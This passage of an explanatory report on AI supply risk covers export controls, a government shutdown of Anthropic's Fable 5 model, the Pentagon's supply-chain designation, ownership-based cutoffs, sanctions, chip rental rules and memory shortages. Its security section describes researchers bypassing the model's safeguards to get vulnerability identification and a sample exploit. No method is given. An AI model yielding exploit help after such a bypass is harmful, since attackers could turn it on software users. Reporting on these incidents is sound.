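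Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so the court never decided whether BIS can control remote access to a model. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said that until there are clear rules, every company building on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but the timing supports her point. Legion filed eleven days after the shutdown and the models were back eight days later, so a customer who needs a service next week can't rely on a lawsuit, even with a good contract.

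### The security dispute

The government gave no public explanation when it sent the letter. Officials and Anthropic later said the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

The concern was reasonable in principle because Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could completely remove Fable 5's safeguards, anyone could use those abilities.

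Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. When it ran the same tasks on other models, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese developer.

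Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. But the government has not published tests that contradict them, and they are specific enough for others to check. They are good evidence about the bypass that Amazon reported, but much weaker evidence about bypasses that nobody had found. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

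The two sides therefore also disagreed about how much evidence should justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it argued that if a narrow bypass were enough, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. An official could reply that if the government waits for proof of a serious bypass, someone will already have one by the time it acts.

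Both sides gained something from the settlement. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about bypasses, and a share of its computing power for research. Customers took no part in the talks and could not have predicted from the technical evidence how long the talks would last.

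### Other routes to losing a model

Suppliers and governments have cut customers off in at least three other ways, with warnings that ranged from none to several months.

| Case | Warning | How long it lasted | Who lost access | What a customer could have prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | None | 19 days for Fable 5 | All customers worldwide | An older model, tested and ready |
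| Pentagon designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | Three days for Anthropic, up to 180 for Pentagon offices | Partly still in force | The Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | A list of AI use by contract, and a second developer |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | None | Indefinite | Companies with majority owners in China and other excluded places | An ownership check, and a model from elsewhere |
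| EU sanctions on Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Four days after the listing | About eight days | One Indian refiner | Separate email and its own copies of data |
| US sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, 2025 | Apparently some weeks | Indefinite | One official | A second account with a provider outside the United States |

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. Anthropic let military customers use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude.

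The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 pm that day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic received his formal letter on 4 March.

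Several agencies cut off Claude before they knew what depended on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A dependency register would have let the agencies identify dependencies and alternatives before cutting off the model.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. No American company had received one before. Hegseth used two laws to issue the designation, and the courts have so far disagreed about the result.

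On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down Anthropic's designation under Section 3252 of the defence procurement code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert national security systems. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

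The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers risks from any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under this law by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority considered Anthropic's conduct and disregarded its motives. On this reading, a supplier with no hostile intent can be a risk if it is willing to enforce limits on how the Pentagon uses its product. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier excluded.

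Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, cited the risk that overly constrained models could shut down during a military operation. Judge Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. These points conflict less than they seem to, because a model can refuse a request without any action by its developer. Commercial customers are more exposed than the Pentagon to a shutdown by Anthropic, which can switch off a model that it runs for them, as the June shutdown showed.

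On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, so contractors should plan on the FASCSA designation remaining in force.

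Under that designation, contractors may not use Anthropic's products to perform Pentagon contracts that contain the relevant clauses. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a contractor that finds such use must report it within three business days and submit a correction plan within ten, though it can ask for a waiver for a particular programme. The government has acknowledged in court that commercial use of Claude outside Pentagon work remains lawful.

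The demands have often gone further than the rule. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes offices and large contractors sending forms with different questions and deadlines, some of which asked suppliers to certify that their systems contained no Anthropic product. Many of the longer questionnaires cite the law against false statements to the government, so signing one carelessly can have serious consequences. The firm advises contractors to work out which contract and clause a request relies on, and to certify only what they have checked.

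Software that a contractor wrote with Claude's help is harder to classify, because the finished program may contain no AI. Even so, A&O Shearman warns that an aggressive reading of FASCSA could cover code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general licence, if the code ends up in a Pentagon system. Few companies record which tool wrote which part of a program, and such records are very difficult to reconstruct later.

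Customers outside defence also reacted. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but some customers had already left by then.

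The Pentagon's move off Anthropic's products shows how long replacing a model can take. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered offices to remove the products within 180 days, a deadline that passed at the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude. Classified systems need unusually slow security approvals, and the litigation may have complicated the move. But the Pentagon had a very large budget, several willing suppliers and a strong wish to leave, and it still needed more than six months.

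### Developers that refuse customers by ownership

AI companies also cut off customers on their own initiative. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their access from 9 July, giving them about two weeks' notice. The block depended on location, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could keep its access.

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the organisation itself operates. The two main reasons it gave were that Chinese law can oblige companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could use Claude to help its parent build competing models, for example through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

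Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese group owns 70% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the group 42% of the German firm, which is below the limit. But the group controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so a test that follows majority control down the chain would exclude the German firm. The US Treasury uses this kind of test for its own sanctions. A company with owners like these should ask its supplier which method it applies, and preferably get the answer in writing.

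The ban also affects people outside China who use Chinese-owned products. In November 2025 Trae, a coding tool owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, stopped offering Claude to its users outside China. They lost the model because of who owned the tool, although they had not breached Anthropic's terms themselves.

A supplier may also restrict a company's access to a model because of who might buy the company, even when rivalry between states plays no part. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, an American maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Companies considering a sale should therefore check how each AI supplier would treat the buyer.

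A customer that a developer excludes in this way has fewer options than one that needs an export licence. It can ask only the developer for an exception, and a court will normally look only at the contract. Companies can prepare by having another model available that the same rule doesn't restrict. For a company with Chinese owners, that probably means an open-weight model on its own servers or a supplier outside the United States.

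### Sanctions on a customer

The best-known sanctions cases involve Microsoft's email and office software. They matter for AI because companies that sell such software often sell AI too, and a supplier that has to stop serving a customer usually has to withdraw all its products and services.

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest refineries. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services within about two days.

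Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut it off, and that it had lost access to its own data as well as the software. Microsoft said little in public except that it was in talks with the European Union about keeping Nayara's services running. A supplier with a large European business has good reason to obey European sanctions everywhere, whatever its home government requires. Nayara's register should therefore have listed the European Union, along with the United States and India, among the authorities that could interfere with Microsoft's service.

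Rosneft owns just under half of Nayara. A company that checked only the usual 50% ownership threshold would have concluded that sanctions didn't apply to Nayara, but the European Union sanctioned it by name.

The International Criminal Court case is more disputed. President Trump authorised sanctions on the court in February 2025, and they soon covered its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington could cut off an international institution.

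Microsoft gives a different version of events. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both versions can be true, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. In its statement, Microsoft did not say who disconnected Khan or whether the court agreed to it.

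The case is therefore weaker evidence of a general shutdown than its reputation suggests, but it is good evidence that sanctions on one person can affect an organisation's ordinary software. The court evidently took the risk seriously, since in autumn 2025 it confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. A private company should check whether its own contract includes a similar promise. Even if it does, the service might be down for some time before a successful lawsuit restores it. Seventeen days is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic needed that long to get its first injunction.

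### What to record about each supplier

These cases add several entries to the dependency register. A company can fill in most of them from its contracts and software settings.

- Any alias or automatic routing that decides which model a system uses. Where a supplier chooses the model, the company should ask for notice of changes.
- Which fallbacks would survive an order against one model, against everything the developer makes, or against a group of users. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback in June but useless to a Pentagon contractor. How much to spend on closing such gaps is a separate decision.
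- The company's own owners, down the whole chain, with any planned sale. The supplier's current ownership rule should be next to them, with the date someone last read it.
- The customers whose contracts restrict the company's choice of AI, and the systems and software it uses in their work. For a defence contractor this should include tools that only help to write code.
- The supplier's terms for suspending service: how much notice it must give, whether it refunds prepaid fees, how long the customer can still retrieve data, and whether it will contest a government order.
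- The place where the company keeps its own copies of instructions, test results, logs and documents. They are of little use if they sit in an account that the supplier has just closed.
- The supplier's rules on keeping customers' data. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate bypasses, and a company that had promised its own clients immediate deletion may have been unable to use the model at all.

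During a suspension, someone should also record when access stopped, which systems failed, what replaced them and what the change cost. Greenberg Traurig recommends keeping these records to show compliance. They may also help a government contractor recover some of the cost of a forced change. JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* notes that contractors who tried to reconstruct their costs afterwards have largely recovered nothing.

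## Buying and renting AI chips under export controls

AI chips take longer to replace than AI models, which companies can often switch within weeks. American rules on who may buy or rent chips also keep changing, so an order that is lawful when a company signs it may need a licence by the time the servers arrive.

### How often a buyer's position changed

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The first version covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

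CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for relying too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. BIS's replacement rule of October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dropped the link-speed limit, and Chinese customers lost access to the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, which worked until the government's letters of April 2025 required licences for it. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would grant those licences.

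The case-by-case review of January 2026 covers the H200 and equivalent chips only if they were already on sale in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A buyer in Shanghai could order an H20 without a licence in March 2025 but needed one in May. By January 2026, the same buyer had a fair chance of getting a licence for a chip more than six times as fast.

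Buyers outside China faced different surprises. The table follows two hypothetical firms in Singapore that want advanced Nvidia chips such as the H100, one owned by a Chinese group and the other by a local family.

| Date | What BIS did | Chinese-owned firm | Family-owned firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China | Usually no licence | No licence |
| November 2023 | Made the licence depend on the ultimate parent | Licence needed | No licence |
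| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | Licence needed | Licence needed from May, with exceptions |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Unclear | No licence |
| May 2026 | Issued guidance on the ultimate parent | Licence needed | No licence |
| November 2026 | Added controls on Singapore and on rented computing power | Licence needed, and large-scale renting may need one too | Licence needed |

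The Chinese-owned firm's position was unclear in 2025 because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved the parent rule into the Diffusion Rule in January and then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May. A buyer could reasonably think that the parent rule had lapsed as well. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, said that the parent rule had applied all along. A supplier that had acted on the wrong assumption had by then been violating the rule for up to a year. BIS added that, "until further notice", bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Less than six months later, a new rule set a deadline for many of these operators.

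In September 2025 BIS also extended the Entity List's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended that change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). That date has passed, so a company should check whether BIS renewed the suspension before it treats a listed group's unlisted subsidiary as safe.

The six dates in the table are about ten months apart on average. At that pace, three or four more changes would occur during a three-year chip lease.

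### Why renting stayed outside the rules

For four years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company barred from buying Nvidia's A100, could still rent it through third parties. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services had left rented computing capacity outside the export rules.

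On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental of AI chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. IAPS, a think tank that supported the bill, acknowledged in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing controls did not clearly cover rented computing power. But industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving BIS such broad power, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May.

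### The rule of November 2026

BIS then acted without the bill, releasing an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, before the public had commented on it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert who had never seen it before. Companies may also find it harder to get guidance, because the officials who answer their questions did not draft the rule.

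The rule controls the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China (called covered customers below). "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000.

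Under export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who will use the chips.

**Changes of use.** The rule also affects operators that bought their chips long ago, because American export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought chips in 2025 for European customers. If it reassigns enough of them to a Chinese group in 2027, it may need a licence, even though the chips stay in the same building. The same applies to an operator that bought its chips second-hand. The rule also covers foreign-made servers in which American chips are a small part of the value, which many other export rules would exempt.

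Advanced chips now need a licence to enter five more countries, whoever will use them: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion there, where goods go to a user or place that the licence or the law does not allow, higher than normal.

This requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud operator can therefore add chips in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor there has to wait for one. Customers in those countries who want capacity soon will probably turn to the American operators, so a control aimed at China also makes Southeast Asian companies more dependent on suppliers under one government.

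**Existing services.** A data centre that already gave covered customers significant computing power has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date does not appear to be enough. Public comments close on 19 January, so an operator that waits until then to see whether BIS softens the rule would have four weeks left to obtain a licence. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

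Commercial recommendation systems, which choose products or posts for users, can qualify for a licence exemption if the operator meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. A Chinese shopping app that met them could keep using a data centre in Singapore to recommend shoes. If the same company used that much computing power to train a language model, its supplier would need a licence.

The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights. BIS had not used that classification in the June letter to Anthropic.

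Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, so operators with covered customers cannot assume that BIS accepts everything they did before November. The rule applies to exports and foreign transfers, so it appears not to cover chips that never left the United States, but operators should get legal advice before relying on that.

### Working out the threshold

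The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

An operator can therefore give covered customers 758 of these chips at one site without crossing the threshold. The limit is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same computing speed. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to cross the threshold.

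| Chips available to covered customers | Total TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s at one site | 11,994,592 | No |
| 759 H100s at one site | 12,010,416 | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two separate sites | 7,912,000 each | No |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15,824,000 together | Yes |

Data centres are linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sharing only a billing system probably does not link two buildings, but using software that moves jobs to whichever building has free chips probably does. Most cloud operators build their sites to share jobs this way because it wastes less capacity.

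Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve covered customers from the rest of their networks. The separation has to be technical, because the definition depends on what the network does, not on which subsidiary owns each building.

The threshold applies to the computing power that covered customers receive, not the size of the data centre. A site with 20,000 H100s is below it if the only covered customer is a Chinese tenant using 300 of them. Because the rule uses the plural "companies", the safer reading is that an operator has to add such tenants together. The operator should also count the most chips they can access at once, since a monthly average could be below the limit even if they exceeded it for a week.

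The threshold allows a good deal of ordinary business use and the training of small models. To train a frontier model, a covered customer would need a licensed site or a very long wait. If 758 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly nine times as much.

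### What each party should check

A **cloud operator** has the most to do, because it sees the customers and controls the machines.

1. Find each customer's ultimate parent and where it has its headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's demand for checks on "any direct or indirect ownership or control", which is wider than the headquarters test and includes minority owners.
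2. Ask resellers who their customers are. A German reseller may be renting the capacity on behalf of a Chinese group.
3. Add up the TPP available to covered customers at each site and across linked sites, and set an alarm well below 12,000,000.
4. Repeat the sum when a customer changes owner or asks for more capacity, and when engineers connect two sites.
5. Keep the evidence for each decision. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud providers early in 2026 to verify customers and document individual transactions, and the November rule makes that advice more urgent.

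A **tenant**, meaning a company that rents the chips, should first check its own owners, since having a Chinese ultimate parent can put it on the operator's list of covered customers. It should then check who its clients are. The rule covers computing power that an operator provides "to or for" covered customers, so a London consultancy that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen may count towards the threshold even if all its owners are British.

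Tenants with no link to China still have a reason to ask about an operator's other customers. If the operator misses the February deadline, any export restrictions would limit its supply of new chips, and the shortage would affect all its customers. A tenant should ask whether the operator serves covered customers above the threshold and whether it has the licence. If the site is in one of the five countries, the tenant should also ask whether the operator's planned expansion depends on licences it has not yet received.

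A **chip buyer** needs to know where the chips will go, who will use them and whether either could change. A European company that moves servers from Frankfurt to its own office in Singapore is re-exporting them, and may need a licence even though it sells nothing. Buyers of used servers should ask for the export history, because the ban on knowingly dealing in illegally exported goods also applies to them.

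All three should look for signs of diversion.

- The customer appeared after October 2022, has no history in computing and wants a very large number of chips.
- It will not name its parent or the people who will use the chips.
- The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder or an ordinary office.
- It refuses installation, warranty or technical support, which a real data centre would normally want.
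- Several apparently unrelated tenants each ask for slightly less than the threshold, and the same person negotiates for all of them.
- The site does not have enough electricity. Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 758 chips need nearly a megawatt before cooling, and a warehouse without a connection of that size cannot be their final destination.

Honest start-ups often show one or two of these signs, so a supplier that sees one should ask for an explanation, check it and record the answer. A supplier that ignores an obvious sign will struggle to show later that it did not know.

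### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power from Nvidia chips, shows how late an official warning can come. Johnson says its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes the sequence of events. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company's premises with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

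BIS announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything that American export rules cover, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

The legal standard for a listing is low. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not state that anyone had diverted chips, and Bot Mutiny found no criminal charges against Megaspeed. One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and has promised to use every legal means to protect its rights, but Apex's suppliers have to comply with the listing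 in the meantime.

Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before Megaspeed was added to the Entity List. A company that screened its suppliers only against that list would have approved Megaspeed throughout that time. Newspapers reported on the investigation in October 2025, so a press search after that would have found it. The date of a listing can depend on politics as well as evidence. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department held up the listing for months, and House Democrats have asked for the records.

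Screening by name is also unreliable. A search for "Megaspeed" would miss MSFusion, Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, which are among the seven companies, and the list gives "7Road International" as an alias of two others. BIS can also add many names at once. It added 140 companies in December 2024, along with new guidance on warning signs, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. A company should therefore repeat its screening regularly and check for shared directors and addresses as well as matching names.

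A listing does not by itself bar customers from renting from the listed company. But the company can no longer easily get replacement parts or software updates, so its service is likely to get worse. Customers may also need an export licence to upload their own software to its servers. A Megaspeed customer would have had good reason to retrieve its data and leave that week.

### Whether tighter controls work

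A company's future depends on whether export controls work and Washington keeps tightening them, or whether they mainly push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group estimated the results of two policies by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

Rhodium combined two possible US policies with slow and fast growth in China's own chip production. Under the more lenient policy, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese firms may rent computing power from big American cloud companies. Under the stricter policy, the government enforces its controls on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China.

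| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, slow Chinese growth | US lead in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement roughly doubles the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, its benefit depends mostly on how well Chinese factories do. If they struggle, the lead is more than three times as large under the strict policy as under the lenient one. If they do well, the difference is smaller, with a lead of 5 times under the strict policy and 3 times under the lenient one.

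The ratios also allow a rough test of the argument that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Even if the argument is completely right, so that strict controls cause fast growth and lenient ones cause slow growth, Rhodium's numbers imply a fivefold American lead in 2030 under either policy, and a larger lead under strict controls in the years before.

The ratio favours the controls, but it leaves out the money that American chipmakers would lose, the chips that a successful Chinese industry could sell to other countries, and everything after 2030. The figures are also estimates for policies that nobody has carried out. Rhodium expects the government to follow a muddled path between those policies, because it fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing.

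The United States' large lead in hardware has produced a much smaller lead in models. Senators who wrote to the Commerce Department in November cited estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Enforcement has been patchy. The Commerce and Justice departments say seventeen people have been charged under the Trump administration, in six investigations, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The charges show that the government is catching smugglers, but also that a great many chips may have got through. The November rule also has a gap. Its threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because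 training needs fast links between chips, but it could serve millions of users.

People disagree about the controls partly because they disagree about how AI will develop. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect AI systems to take over more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that gives a decisive advantage to the first developer to achieve it, even a lead of a year or two in computing power matters a great deal. Some of them add that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too.

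Nvidia's Jensen Huang treats AI self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. On that view, a temporary lead in AI matters less, and selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a stake in this debate, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

The argument for dependence has a serious weakness because Beijing does not want to depend on American chips. Rhodium describes the Chinese government as trying to give them up to build its own industry. If so, more sales would help Chinese developers now without making them dependent later. Supporters of sales can reply that American controls gave Beijing its reason to do this. They can also point to the Huawei phone that appeared in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well ahead of the 14 to 16 nanometre level at which the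 controls were meant to hold China. But even if the controls started China's effort to replace American chips, lifting them now would not necessarily end it.

Rhodium's estimates suggest that tighter enforcement would hold back China's computing power for some years. Whether the American advantage lasts into the 2030s depends on how quickly Chinese chip factories improve, which American policy only partly determines.

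### What to plan for

If the controls tighten and hold, companies should expect to face more questions about who owns them and to see non-American firms' data centres in Southeast Asia grow more slowly. A company that needs capacity there could reserve it with an American operator, which is quicker but makes the company more dependent on the United States. Alternatively, it could choose a country outside the five, such as Japan or Australia. Chinese-owned companies should assume that they will need a licence for large-scale access to American chips wherever they operate.

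If China succeeds in making its own chips, multinational companies will probably have to run separate AI systems on Chinese hardware for their Chinese business. Most other companies could not simply add Huawei as a second source, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may break American export rules. A company with Chinese operations should therefore write software that can run on both Chinese and non-Chinese chips, keep the two systems separate, and take legal advice before using the Chinese chips.

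Rhodium's muddled path may be the hardest to plan for, because a company could prepare for one rule and then face the opposite one. On 20 November, the day after the new rule took effect, Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties", but he gave no details and had not briefed his officials. After a remark like that, it would be sensible for a company to delay a large non-refundable deposit on a project in Malaysia until the government explains what he meant, but it should not cancel the project.

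Contracts can protect buyers and tenants from some of this uncertainty. A buyer can make payment depend on the export licence, agree in advance who bears the cost of a delay, and get its deposit back if BIS refuses the licence. A tenant can ask for the right to move its reserved capacity to another country, and for prompt notice if the operator loses a licence or receives an enquiry from BIS. Suppliers with long waiting lists may refuse such terms to small customers, who could instead pay more for a shorter lease so that they can leave when the rules change again.

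## Shortages and retaliation in the hardware supply

A company can comply with every export rule and still fail to get hardware. Larger buyers may have reserved the supply, as AI companies did with memory chips in 2026. Or a government may hold back a part or a raw material during a dispute with another government. China did this in 2025 with rare earths and with chips from Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer.

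### The memory shortage of 2026

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory, both types of DRAM, on the same kind of silicon wafer in the same factories. For high-bandwidth memory, they stack eight or more thinned chips and join them with thousands of vertical connections. The connections take up room on each chip, and one bad chip can ruin a stack. As a result, a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to Micron.

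Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers, and each wafer can make either one unit of ordinary memory or a third of a unit of high-bandwidth memory. If it uses 20 wafers for high-bandwidth memory, it makes 80 units of ordinary memory. If it then switches ten more wafers to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary output falls 12.5%, to 70 units, and the factory gains only 3.3 units of high-bandwidth memory.

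Manufacturers accept this trade because AI companies pay much more and commit years ahead. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory, so laptop makers compete with data centres for finished chips as well as wafers, and new factories take years to build.

A basic laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October, more than double its price a year earlier, according to Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*. The price had set a record every month since April 2025. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to the Counterpoint estimates in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Together these give the change in the average price:

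4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Buyers paid about four and a half times as much for the same quantity of memory. Some of that increase probably came from a shift towards stacked memory, which is more expensive, so the price of a particular product may have risen less.

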